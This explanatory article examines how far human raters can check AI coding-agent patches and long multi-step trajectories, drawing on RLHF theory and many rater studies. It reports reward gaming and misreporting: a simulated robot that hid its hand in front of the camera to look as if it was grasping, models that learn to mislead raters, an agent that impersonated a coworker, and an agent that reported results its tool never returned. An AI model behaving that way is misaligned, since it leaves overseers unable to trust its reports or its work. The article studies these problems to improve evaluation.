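# Human raters' limited ability to verify AI agent code and multi-step trajectories

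## What a human rating measures

An AI agent is a language model (a program that has learned to write from very large amounts of text) connected to tools, so that it can read files, run commands and edit code over many steps before it reports back. Raters are the people who judge an agent's work. They include annotators paid by companies, participants recruited by researchers, and ordinary users who press a thumbs-up button or pick the better of two answers.

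Developers use human ratings to find out which of two models people prefer, and to train models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model so that its outputs score highly on a reward derived from human judgments. In both uses, a rating records what someone thought after looking at an output for a while, not whether the output was correct. Raters can misjudge a long piece of agent work because they may have ten minutes to rate something that could take an afternoon to check.

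### From ratings to training

The method developed in simulated robotics and video games, where some goals, such as a backflip, are easy to recognise but hard to write as a formula. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on human comparisons. A rater watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, called it a tie, or said they couldn't be compared. This took three to five seconds on average. A separate neural network learned to predict the raters' choices, and the agent was trained on those predictions, so people had to give feedback on less than 1% of its behaviour. Training the backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

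The short clips saved raters time. Some earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole trajectories, the full sequences of what an agent observed and did, which Christiano and colleagues estimate takes about ten times as much human time per judgment.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a similar three-step process for language models. First, developers use examples of good answers to teach a raw model to follow instructions. Raters then compare answers to the same prompt, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a rater would choose. Finally, the first model answers a large set of prompts, the reward model scores every answer without a person reading each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the first model towards answers that score well. For InstructGPT, a 2022 model, OpenAI used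 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the last stage. The process relies on an intuition, stated by Lambert, that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

The reward model gives each answer a number, r. The usual assumption, which goes back to a 1952 model of paired comparisons by Bradley and Terry, is that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

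P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices that raters actually made. In the last stage the developers maximise

average r − β × D

where D measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point and β sets the price of drifting. They need the penalty because a model that chases the score too freely goes wrong. Lambert's examples include repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that a reader can follow all the way to an extremely wrong answer.

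Much of what the rater knew is lost. Only differences between scores count, so adding ten to every score changes nothing, and no particular score means "correct". The winning answer is only better than the others shown, and all of them may be wrong. Some early projects let raters mark on an eight-point scale how strongly they preferred an answer, but the developers reduced this to a plain choice before training, so a hesitant verdict counted as much as a confident one. In the 2017 experiments, the experimenters left out any comparison where the rater declared the two clips incomparable. Losing this information hardly matters when raters compare backflips, but it might matter a lot when they compare 600-line programs and often can't tell which is better.

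RLHF is now only one part of training. Lambert puts it beside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check supplies the reward, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the known one. Code is well suited to such checks. Developers also get some of their preference judgments from AI models, and the mix of human and AI judgments behind the latest models is not public. Concerns about human approval therefore apply to the part of an agent's training in which the reward comes from people's judgments or a model's imitation of them, and nobody outside the companies knows how large that part is.

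### Correctness, approval and proxy reward

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) usefully distinguishes three quantities that could improve when RLHF makes a model "better". Correctness is whether the output does what the user asked. A full test suite or experts without a time limit can establish it, but either is usually too expensive for routine use. Approval is a rater's verdict that the output is correct, or better than another, whether or not the verdict is right. The proxy reward is the automatic signal that training optimises, typically the reward model's score.

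Proxy reward and approval can diverge because the reward model mispredicts what raters would say, and more ratings can expose this error. Lambert reproduces a 2022 test in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic split a set of human preferences in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a language model against only one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in that reward model's score no longer came with gains in the other's.

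The same test cannot detect when approval diverges from correctness. Both halves of the data come from the same sort of people working under the same time limits, so if the same thing misleads all of them, both reward models learn the error. Christiano and colleagues accounted for rater error by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, and random errors average out over many comparisons. Systematic errors do not, and the reward model cannot distinguish them from preferences. Lambert lists several, including biases toward longer answers, certain formatting, and agreement with the rater's own views. He adds that the length and formatting biases are easier to detect and correct in training.

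Approval is a rate over all outputs, right and wrong together, so it can hide mistakes. Take 100 invented outputs, of which 60 are correct:

| | Rater approves | Rater rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Incorrect outputs | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| All outputs | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Correctness is 60% and approval is 60%, which looks like perfect agreement, yet the raters got 24 of the 100 wrong. The false positive rate is the share of incorrect outputs that raters accept as correct, here 12 out of 40, or 30%. (The share of approved outputs that are incorrect is a different number, 12 out of 60, or 20%.)

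Suppose further training raises approval to 72% while correctness stays at 60%. Raters may have got better at recognising correct work, and now approve all 60 correct outputs and the same 12 incorrect ones, which leaves the false positive rate at 30%. Or they may approve 48 correct outputs, as before, and 24 incorrect ones, in which case the whole rise comes from incorrect work and the false positive rate has doubled to 60%. The approval rate is the same in both cases.

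The false positive rate can also rise when raters approve the same wrong outputs as before. Suppose 20 of the 40 incorrect outputs had blatant errors that raters always caught. A better model that fixes just those 20 leaves 20 incorrect outputs, of which raters still approve 12, so the rate again rises to 60%. A fair comparison of two models therefore has to be limited, at a minimum, to tasks that both got wrong, which is how Wen and colleagues calculate the rate in their experiments on programming and question-answering.

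### The hand that seemed to grasp

Raters approved incorrect behavior early in the history of the method. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced its work with the AI laboratory DeepMind, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. Raters judged the robot from video, and it ended up placing its hand between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding it.

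OpenAI says such agents "trick the evaluators", but the behavior can be explained without a plan to deceive. Training strengthened whatever the raters preferred, and hovering between the camera and the object was presumably easier to learn than a working grip. More comparisons from the same camera would only have confirmed the mistake. OpenAI dealt with it by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth, without changing the learning algorithm.

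This is one anecdote, with no count of how often it happened, and a side view would have revealed the problem. The 2017 paper's results on the Atari game Qbert also suggest the same dependence on raters. Agents that learned from human comparisons never got past the first level, while agents that learned from comparisons generated from the game's true score eventually did about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of the game are confusing to judge.

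### What an agent hands over

A coding agent produces changes to the code, a trajectory (its reasoning, tool calls, their results, and its edits along the way), and a closing message reporting what it did. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the complete record of an attempt from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. For example, a flight-booking agent may end by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

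Anthropic treats "trace" and "trajectory" as synonyms for the complete record. When a person does the rating, it helps to use "trajectory" for everything the agent did and "trace" for the part or summary of it that the rater sees. Raters often see little of the trajectory. Rating tools built for chat show a conversation and two candidate answers, and according to Lambert they normally collect a preference only on the final turn. Somebody using a coding agent will read the closing message, perhaps skim the changed lines, and perhaps run the program once. Wen and colleagues gave their programming raters the problem, one finished program and ten minutes, and let them run their own tests. The paper notes that untrained, anonymous users of public voting sites may spend only about a minute.

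Anthropic's guide recommends reading trajectories to catch subtle problems that automatic checks miss, but describes the work as time-intensive, inconsistent in coverage, prone to reviewer fatigue and impossible to scale. It also advises grading what the agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid routes that nobody anticipated. This is sensible when somebody can inspect the product. It helps less when the rater sees only the closing message, or when the harm lies outside the product, such as a file the agent deleted along the way. Theorists use the term "partial observation" for the situation of a rater who sees only some of what the agent did and caused.

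### The argument in four premises

The worry about rating agents runs as follows:

1. Checking an agent's work properly takes more time than raters have.
2. Raters who cannot check judge by how the work looks.
3. Training on their judgments therefore rewards looking right.
4. So training rewards extensive-looking work (long, documented, thoroughly reported) whether or not it is correct.

Any of these steps could fail. Raters may have quick checks that catch most errors. Appearance may be a decent guide to correctness if programs that come with tests and a clear explanation are right more often, though training that rewards appearance could weaken that connection. Automatic tests may supply so much of the reward that human ratings hardly affect it. The claim that raters favor work that looks extensive, and not just work that looks right, needs separate evidence, because a rater who is short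 of time might prefer a short answer.

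## Checking code within a few minutes

Checking a program can take ten seconds or several days, depending on what the program does and how sure the rater wants to be. A rater can read the code, run it on a few inputs, or run a full set of tests, and each method catches some mistakes that the others miss.

### Reading, running and testing

To judge a program by reading it, a rater has to work out what the computer would do at each step. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *BigCodeArena*, call this mentally exhausting for long pieces of code, and they cite studies from 1990 to 2024 in which people often misjudged programs they hadn't run. In one of their examples, a user asked two models for a gallery website. Both programs looked reasonable, and it was hard to tell which was better by reading them. When the code ran, one site displayed a neat grid of images and the other was worse.

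Still, reading can catch mistakes that a few test runs would miss. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) discusses a Python function that should open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". The function checks whether the file's path begins with those characters. It opens files in the folder and refuses files in "/home", so it passes the obvious tests. But it also opens files in "/safedir-old", because their paths begin with the same characters. A programmer who knows this mistake would spot it quickly, but others would probably think the check looked fine.

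Running a program on one input shows what it does with that input. The rater also has to know the right answer, which is easy to find when the program sorts three numbers but takes a lot of work when it finds the shortest route through a network of 10,000 points.

A full test suite pairs inputs with correct answers worked out in advance. It is slow to write but usually runs in seconds. The programming problems Wen and colleagues used come with an average of 34 tests each, written by people with no time limit. Most requests to coding agents come with no such suite, or with one that covers only part of the request.

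### Can raters run the code?

A common simplification is that raters judge code only by looking at it. That's true of some set-ups and false of others.

Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models, shows code as text. Zhuo and colleagues built BigCodeArena on top of it to run the code as well. Voters can click through the resulting web page or play the game, and they can edit the code and run it again. The site shows the results only when both are ready, so that voters don't favour the faster model. It collected about 14,000 conversations over five months. Zhuo and colleagues ranked the models using only 4,731 votes, from conversations with at least two exchanges in which the code had run.

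*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that NVIDIA released for training reward models. It includes 8,857 comparisons of code answers, each judged by at least three raters with work experience in software engineering. Raters could search the web but couldn't use AI tools. The guidelines told them to check whether the code had enough comments and followed an established style, and to put helpfulness and correctness first in the overall ranking. They set no time limit and didn't tell raters to run the code, although a conscientious engineer might have run it anyway.

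Raters in this dataset agreed closely, with a score of 0.90 for code on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But Wang and colleagues calculated the score after removing outlying ratings and discarding comparisons on which raters still differed widely. High agreement also doesn't show that the ratings are correct, because raters may all overlook the same bug.

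OpenAI has used more generous conditions. McAleese and colleagues asked contractors from the pool that rates answers for ChatGPT's training to write code reviews. The contractors could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks, and they spent a median of about fifty minutes per answer. In a separate experiment, contractors from the same pool had twenty minutes to decide which of two programs was correct and couldn't run either.

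OpenAI also measured how long experts take to judge professional work more generally. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected tasks from 44 occupations, with products such as reports, spreadsheets and slide decks. Experts from the same occupation then compared models' work with a human professional's, without being told which was which.

| Set-up | Could raters run the code? | Time |
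|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, programming problems | Yes, on inputs of their own | 10-minute limit, of which they used about 9 |
| McAleese and colleagues, written reviews | Yes | Median of about 50 minutes |
| McAleese and colleagues, choice between two programs | No | 20-minute limit |
| Wang and colleagues, code comparisons | No instruction either way | No limit in the guidelines |
| Zhuo and colleagues, public votes | Yes, and edit it | Up to the voter |
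| Patwardhan and colleagues, professional tasks | Mostly documents, not code | Over an hour per comparison |

In GDPval, experts took an average of 109 minutes the first time they graded a task, while professionals took an average of 404 minutes to do one. Grading was therefore almost four times as fast, consistent with the intuition behind RLHF that judging work is easier than doing it. But most raters get far less than 109 minutes, and even at this pace two experts agreed on only 71% of comparisons.

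Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated how much time a model saves after careful review. GPT-5, a leading model in 2025, finished the tasks about 90 times faster than the professionals. If an expert spends 109 minutes reviewing each result, then does the whole task by hand in the 61% of cases where the model's version didn't win, the speed-up falls to 1.12 times. With the older GPT-4o, reviewing and redoing the work took longer than doing the tasks without the model. The calculation may understate the savings, because a losing version may need only small repairs, but it suggests that users who want to save time have a strong reason to skimp on checking.

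### What three passing tests are worth

Suppose a program gives the wrong answer on 5% of valid inputs, and a rater tests it on three inputs picked at random. Each test passes with probability 0.95, so all three pass with probability

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86

The rater sees three correct answers 86% of the time, although the program is wrong.

More generally, a program that fails on a share p of inputs passes n independent random tests with probability (1 − p)^n. To catch it with 95% probability, the rater needs enough tests to push this number down to 0.05, which means

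n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p this comes to roughly 3/p. When p is 5%, the exact answer is 59 tests.

| Share of inputs on which the program fails | Chance of passing 3 random tests | Chance of passing 34 random tests | Random tests needed to catch it with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | almost zero | 5 |
| 20% | 51% | 0.05% | 14 |
| 5% | 86% | 17% | 59 |
| 1% | 97% | 71% | 299 |

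Three quick tests usually catch badly broken programs but often miss ones that are nearly right. If 60% of a model's programs are correct and the other 40% each fail on half of all inputs, three passing tests raise the chance that a program is correct from 60% to 92%. If the wrong programs fail on only 5% of inputs, the same tests raise it to just 64%. The rater sees three right answers in both cases and would presumably feel equally reassured.

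Checking code within a few minutes gets harder as models improve, because better models probably make fewer of the mistakes that show up on every input. The mistakes that remain take more tests to find.

### Why hand-picked tests usually do worse

Assuming that raters pick test inputs at random is generous to them, because people testing by hand tend to choose inputs whose answers they can work out themselves, such as a short list or a small number. Wen and colleagues' raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided large numbers and long strings.

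Programs often fail on other inputs, such as an empty list, the largest allowed input, or a value exactly at a boundary. If a program fails only on large inputs, a rater who tests only small ones will never see a failure, no matter how many tests they run. The formula above doesn't help, because p is zero for the inputs this rater would try.

A tester who knows where mistakes usually occur can do much better than random testing. For example, a program that treats every fourth year as a leap year is wrong for the three years in every 400 that are divisible by 100 but not by 400, such as 1900 and 2100. Random testing would need about 400 tests to catch this with 95% probability, while a tester who remembers the rule about centuries needs only one. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), a study of AI code reviewers, lists getting this rule wrong as a textbook boundary mistake, along with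 off-by-one errors in splitting results into pages.

Every wrong program that Wen and colleagues' raters approved within ten minutes failed at least one test written by someone without a time limit. This is fairly direct evidence that people with more time catch errors that hurried raters miss, although the test writers worked from the problem and a known solution and didn't have to understand an unfamiliar program.

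### How many bugs people find

The arithmetic implies that raters will miss many errors, and the few studies that have measured this found that they do. In a study by Wen and colleagues, raters accepted about 30% of the wrong programs from a model that had not yet gone through RLHF.

McAleese and colleagues tested people who had more time. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. Other contractors, who reported a median of five years' experience with Python and hadn't seen the descriptions, reviewed the altered code. A further group compared the reviews with the descriptions and rated whether each review had included the inserted bug.

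Even with fifty minutes and the ability to run code, the contractors caught substantially fewer of the inserted bugs than either ChatGPT or CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to criticise code. McAleese and colleagues think the main reason is that contractors made fewer comments per review. They add that contractors sometimes did not know the software library in use and that some of the bugs were very hard to find.

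The design somewhat understates how well people would do in ordinary rating work. Contractors who inserted bugs had an AI critic at hand and were asked to choose bugs that it missed at least one time in three, which made the bugs subtler. Contractors wrote complete reviews more often when McAleese and colleagues used natural mistakes that a rater had already noticed during ChatGPT's training. That set has the opposite bias because it leaves out every mistake that raters overlooked. The rate at which people catch a current model's natural mistakes is probably between the two, but it can't be determined from these sets.

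In the twenty-minute experiment, McAleese and colleagues looked for hard programming problems for which the model had written one program that passed all the tests and one that failed. Contractors had to pick the correct program without running any code. Their accuracy dropped sharply as the problems got harder. The pairs were unusual, because the model needed many attempts to solve problems this hard. But they show that some correct and incorrect programs are hard to tell apart by reading, and that a developer can find such pairs on purpose.

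A second rater doesn't help much when working under the same conditions as the first. McAleese and colleagues took answers from ChatGPT's training data that one rater had called "flawless", most of them not about code. A new rater working alone lowered the rating substantially only 6% of the time. Raters who had a list of possible problems written by CriticGPT did so 24% of the time. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT claimed to have found a problem. Still, it seems that many flaws had survived because nobody had pointed them out, not because raters disagreed about whether they mattered.

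Raters may also have reasons not to look hard for problems. For *HelpSteer3* (2025), a companion dataset to the NVIDIA comparisons, some annotators wrote feedback on a model's answer and others edited the answer in response. Editors sometimes rejected the feedback, but when the researchers inspected a sample of these disputes, the feedback writers were right much more often. This is probably because editors had to fix any serious problem they admitted, while feedback writers only had to report it. The same pressure presumably applies to anyone who has to do more work after finding a bug, including a developer who wants to accept an agent's changes and finish for the day.

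### Changes to a large project

All these measurements involve short programs. The answers in McAleese and colleagues' data averaged under 400 tokens (fragments of words), perhaps forty lines of Python. The researchers note that the code never spanned several files and that reviewers never had to find their way around a project. They also didn't study bugs spread over many lines, which they say can occur in real code. The code answers in the NVIDIA comparisons averaged about 2,100 characters, including the accompanying explanation.

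Agents now mostly work in a repository, which holds all the files in a software project. They receive an issue (a bug report or feature request) and produce a patch, a set of changes that may touch many files. A rater has to find out which parts of the project the patch affects before judging whether it's right.

Just finding the relevant code takes longer than most raters have. For *ContextBench* (2026), trained annotators marked the code relevant to each issue. Even though they could see the issue and a correct patch, they needed 20 to 90 minutes per issue. The researchers capped the time for very large projects to limit cost. The annotators weren't asked to judge whether any patch worked.

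For *SWE-Cycle* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, three full-time professionals checked an AI judge's verdicts on agents' patches. Each had more than two years of Python experience. They had the issue, a correct patch, the agent's patch and the logs from running it, and they checked about one task an hour. Another researcher then rechecked 48 of the 946 cases without seeing the original verdicts, and disagreed with one verdict.

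One disagreement in 48 is a good result, although with so few cases the true rate could be as high as about 11%. It suggests that qualified people with an hour, the logs and a correct solution can reach reliable verdicts. Nobody gave the same cases to raters with ten minutes, so it's impossible to tell how much of the reliability came from the hour and how much from the correct solution, which raters judging new work for a user rarely have.

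An hour per judgment would be expensive for training. At these professionals' pace, one person working full-time would need about sixteen years to rate each of the 33,000 prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model once. A company could afford that, but it would have to pay again for each new set of ratings, and the cost would multiply if it wanted more than one opinion on each prompt.

More time doesn't solve every problem either, because the requirements for a change to a real project are often only partly written down. The arithmetic of random tests assumes that the rater knows which inputs are valid and what the right output is. The problem statement of a small programming puzzle specifies both, but the right behaviour for a patch may depend on how other parts of the project use the changed code, or on conventions that the team knows but didn't mention in the issue. A patch can therefore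 pass the tests and still be rejected by the project's maintainers.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* used functions in its experiments that are wrong only by the standards of a particular field. Software for scheduling aircraft maintenance called for a check only when a plane had exceeded both its limit on flying hours and its limit on flights, but the rule is to check the plane as soon as it exceeds either. A program for insurance premiums divided by 365 even in leap years, but the convention is to use the actual number of days. The code is tidy, runs without errors and does what it appears to do.

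AI reviewers caught between none and all of these mistakes, depending on how obscure the convention was and which model did the reviewing. They did better on a program that charged a flat rate of tax where it should have applied tax brackets, because that error is visible in the arithmetic. The study used only five functions per experiment and tested no human reviewers, so the percentages mean little for raters. But a person who doesn't know the rule faces the same difficulty. Someone who schedules aircraft maintenance might reject the maintenance program in a minute, while a rater without aviation experience could study it for a week, or run a thousand tests and compare the results with their own wrong idea of the answer, and still approve it.

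## Checking a long agent run

Many agents produce no program for a rater to test. A search agent runs dozens of queries, reads web pages and returns an answer or a report. A computer-use agent clicks through websites and desktop applications to book a table or fill in a spreadsheet. Raters can look at the end result, but they often also have to review the trajectory to find out whether the result is right and what else the agent did.

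### Why a run is harder to check than a program

Length is the most obvious obstacle. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,243 failed runs by search agents built on eight openly available models. An average run had 73 messages and about 65,000 tokens, 49,000 of them text returned by searches and page visits. English has roughly three words to every four tokens, so reading all of an average run at 250 words a minute would take more than three hours. The code answers in McAleese and colleagues' study were less than a hundredth as long.

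In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) excluded every log longer than 200,000 characters from their study of failed runs, reasoning that nobody reads that much in one pass. At about four characters per token, the cut-off is 50,000 tokens, which is shorter than the average run in the search-agent collection.

Later steps in an agent run build on earlier ones, so a rater who skips most of the log can miss where an error began. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that planned a trip with a two-night stay. At step 73 it began recording nightly hotel prices as if they covered both nights. Later planning and checking steps reused the figures, and one of them corrected the budget for food and activities but left the hotel total unchanged. A rater who started reading at that correction would have seen an agent that appeared to be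 checking its arithmetic carefully.

In the 1,140 failed runs that Zhang and colleagues collected, the decisive error came a median of 48 steps before the end, and in 28% of runs more than 100 steps followed it. Estimates of how early such errors come vary. Wang, Wen and colleagues put the median error 18% of the way into a run, while Liang and colleagues found 46% of critical errors in the final third. The two studies used different agents and defined the error differently. Wang, Wen and colleagues had a language model look for the earliest fault whose consequences reached the failure, while Liang and colleagues had people mark the step at which the failure became established. Given these results, a rater can't safely read only the beginning or only the end of a run.

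In 72% of the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, the log already contained evidence against the error before the run failed, which a patient reader could find.

Some of what an agent does is never logged, or has changed by the time somebody checks. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed the account it was logged in with to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Only two of its 98 actions changed anything in the company's systems. A rater would have to find those two, and one who read only the last few screens would just see an agent waiting for an answer.

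That log at least recorded the damage. Cui, Huang and colleagues point out in *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) that the evidence of success sometimes lies in files, settings or background processes that the screenshots don't show, which makes the record hard for even people to judge. A rater with access to the machine could inspect it if nobody has reset it since. On the live web this may be impossible, because prices and search results change and pages disappear. Liang and colleagues therefore judged only from the saved record and kept only failures that an annotator could explain from it. Their collection leaves out failures with no trace in the log, which are presumably the ones that raters miss most.

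Finally, a rater has to check the claims in a report one at a time, because nothing like a test suite exists for a search of the open web. For each claim, the rater has to find the source, decide whether it supports the claim, and decide whether to trust it. Claims that something does not exist are particularly slow to check. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) wrote 25 questions that were meant to have no answer, and spent about half an hour on each confirming that it had none.

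A claim can also look well supported because the agent ran the right tool. *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a run in which agents had to look for anomalies in the water flow of an industrial chiller. The agents downloaded the correct data, confirmed that it included the right sensor, and started the anomaly detector, which returned no output. The final message still reported anomalies. To catch this, a rater has to open the third of four steps and notice that the result is blank.

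### What a full check costs

Zhan and colleagues give the most detailed account of the work involved in checking a long run. They studied deep-research agents, which search the web at length and write reports with citations. An automatic evaluator split each run into individual actions and claims, and two specialists with fact-checking experience then reviewed 20 runs. An average run contained about 155 actions and 286 claims. At 10 to 20 seconds per action or claim, reviewing all 20 runs once took a specialist 25 to 50 hours.

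For a single run the arithmetic is

155 + 286 = 441 units

441 × 10 seconds ≈ 74 minutes

441 × 20 seconds = 147 minutes

At the same pace, a rater with ten minutes gets through 30 to 60 units, or 7 to 14% of the run. In fifty minutes, the time OpenAI's contractors typically spent reviewing one short program, the rater would cover between a third and two thirds of the run. In 109 minutes, the time experts spent on a first grading in GDPval, the rater would cover about three quarters of the run at the slower pace and all of it at the faster one.

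Even these figures are probably optimistic. The specialists were checking how the evaluator had handled each unit, so they didn't have to split up the run themselves, and they had the saved pages beside them. Ten seconds is enough to compare a sentence with an open page, but not to find a second source.

How much a partial check reveals depends on how the errors are spread. If a single wrong claim ruins the report and the rater picks units at random, the chance of checking that claim is the same 7 to 14%.

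If errors are common, a small sample will find some. On questions that Zhan and colleagues had selected for being hard, their evaluator classed between 10 and 15% of each agent's claims as fabricated, meaning that nothing the agent had retrieved supported them. A rater who checks 30 random claims from the best of these agents will find at least one fabrication with probability

1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 0.96

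A rater who checks a sample of claims will find a fabrication in nearly every run, so finding one does little to show which of two runs is better. If 10% of the claims in one report and 15% in another are fabricated, a rater who checks 30 claims in each will find fewer fabrications in the better report only about two times in three. About one time in five the rater will find more, and the rest are ties. Because these errors are random, a developer could still get a usable training signal from a very large number of such comparisons, but a single comparison would be a poor basis for trusting any one report.

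Sensible raters start from the result and look up whatever it depends on, and for some tasks one look is enough. Cui and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to buy a particular book. The agent has to open a shop, search, order and pay, but a rater only has to look at the order page. This works well when the task has a definite end state that the rater can still see, but less well for a research report with many separate conclusions. In the travel plan, looking up the hotel's price would have exposed the mistake within a minute or so, but the rater would first have needed a reason to doubt that figure in particular.

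Runs on computers and phones take less time per step to check, perhaps because people take in a screenshot faster than a page of text. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a set of labelled runs of up to 100 steps, in which agents used websites, Android phones, and Windows and Ubuntu desktops. Three annotators independently labelled each of 1,128 runs, and senior reviewers settled disagreements and rechecked the hard cases. This took roughly 800 hours in total, or about 43 minutes of human time per run and at most 14 minutes per initial label.

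Ten minutes is enough to review some runs. Reviewers for Badave and colleagues spent 8 to 12 minutes on each of 225 runs on industrial maintenance questions. The chiller run, which the researchers present as representative, has only four steps. The reviewers also looked only for things the agents had made up or got wrong in their reasoning, not at whether the work was correct, so an agent that failed without inventing anything could pass.

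### How often two raters agree

A rater can judge whether a run succeeded, find the step where it went wrong, or rate how well the agent worked in the circumstances. Raters agree much more on some of these judgments than on others, so a single figure for "agreement on agent runs" is not very informative.

An agent can follow a good process and still fail at the task when something outside its control gets in the way. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that finds the right product but then reaches a login page it has no password for. The outcome is a failure because the user doesn't get the product, but the agent gets full marks for process because it did nothing wrong.

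Rosset and colleagues had at least two annotators judge each of 106 agent runs on live websites, after practicing on ten runs with model answers. The annotators disagreed about the outcome of 22 runs and the process of 29. Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.57 for outcome and 0.45 for process. When annotators scored the process point by point and the researchers counted 80% as a pass, κ fell to 0.36, because two annotators often gave similar scores on opposite sides of that threshold.

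Locating the error is even harder. Zhang and colleagues had 22 computer science graduate students mark the agent role responsible for each failure in *LongRCA Bench* and the earliest step that introduced the decisive error. More than one student worked on some of the runs, which gave the researchers 310 pairs of answers to compare.

| What raters judged | Study | Runs | Agreement between two raters |
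|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one small unit of a run was in order | Zhan and colleagues | 20 | κ 0.83 |
| Whether the run succeeded | Sun and colleagues | 1,128 | 83% |
| Whether the run succeeded | Rosset and colleagues | 106 | 79%, κ 0.57 |
| Whether the agent worked well | Rosset and colleagues | 106 | 73%, κ 0.45 |
| Which role caused the failure | Zhang and colleagues | 294 | 66% |
| Which exact step caused the failure | Zhang and colleagues | 294 | 40% |

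Only 40% of pairs of students chose exactly the same step, though this is far above chance in runs that average 156 steps. Another 10% chose steps within five of each other, about 12% were 6 to 20 steps apart, and 38% were more than 20 apart. If the students had been identifying the same error and disagreeing about where it began, many more pairs should have chosen nearby steps. They seem to have either agreed on both the error and its location or picked different errors.

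The 66% agreement on the responsible role is also less impressive than it looks, because someone who read no runs and always blamed the role most often at fault in each group of tasks would match the final labels 40% of the time.

The students had help that ordinary raters lack. They knew that every run had failed, and they had neutral summaries, written by a language model, to help them navigate the log. Someone rating an agent's work for training doesn't know whether it contains an error. But that rater only has to judge whether the work is acceptable, and can recognise a wrong answer without knowing which step produced it. The students' low scores for locating errors matter most when developers want people to correct an agent at the step where it went wrong, or to reward individual steps.

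### What makes agreement high

The agreement score of 0.83 in Zhan and colleagues' audit shows that people can judge very long runs consistently. The specialists assessed one action or claim at a time rather than the whole report, with the relevant pages at hand. They were trained in the subject and took as long as they needed. They then settled all remaining disagreements by discussion.

Sun and colleagues report 83% agreement on the broader question of whether a run succeeded, with all three annotators agreeing on 75% of runs. The annotators had used the applications before labelling, replayed each run step by step on a purpose-built website, and had to write down their reasons for each verdict. Their calibrated agreement score is 0.80, on a scale like that of κ. Without the calibration, the score would be about 0.66, assuming successes and failures were split as in the final set. That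 is only modestly higher than the 0.57 of Rosset and colleagues.

Agreement has been similar or higher on other sets of web tasks. Rosset and colleagues cite 89% agreement for AgentRewardBench, a set of 1,302 expert-labelled runs, and a κ of about 0.70 for the 300 tasks of WebVoyager, an earlier benchmark. In both cases the main question was whether the agent had completed a task. The professionals who checked SWE-Cycle's patches, whose verdicts held up almost perfectly, had a correct solution to compare against.

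Using several annotators shows which runs are doubtful, though it doesn't make any two annotators more likely to agree. In OSReward the annotators split on 282 of the 1,128 runs. Two senior reviewers then examined these together, and the team discarded 109 runs with remaining quality problems rather than force a label. A similar review removed 60 of the 1,200 runs in *LongRCA Bench*. The cleaned sets are good for testing automatic judges, but they make ordinary agent work look more clear-cut than it is. A company that rates its agent's everyday output can't leave out the awkward cases without losing information about them.

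### Mistakes in the labels

Raters of agent runs can also agree on a wrong verdict. Rosset and colleagues had an expert recheck 30 runs from AgentRewardBench, the set with 89% agreement. The expert judged that 8 of them had failed.

The researchers call this a false positive rate of 27%, but they drew the 30 runs from those that the original annotators had accepted and that had ended within the step limit. The figure is therefore the share of accepted runs that were wrong, and with only 30 runs, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 44%. A false positive rate is the share of wrong runs that annotators accept, which could be much lower or higher. Only one expert checked the runs, using Rosset and colleagues' own standard of success, so some of the eight disagreements may reflect a stricter rule.

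The printed example is a clear mistake, though. The task was to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, and the agent opened one with a phone screenshot. A rater who checked only that the item had a screenshot would have missed the mistake.

Careful procedures reduce labeling errors but don't eliminate them. Sun and colleagues re-examined 373 candidates for a subset of hard runs and found that 18, about 5%, had the wrong label. These candidates were chosen largely because annotators had already disagreed about them, so the error rate among easy runs is presumably lower.

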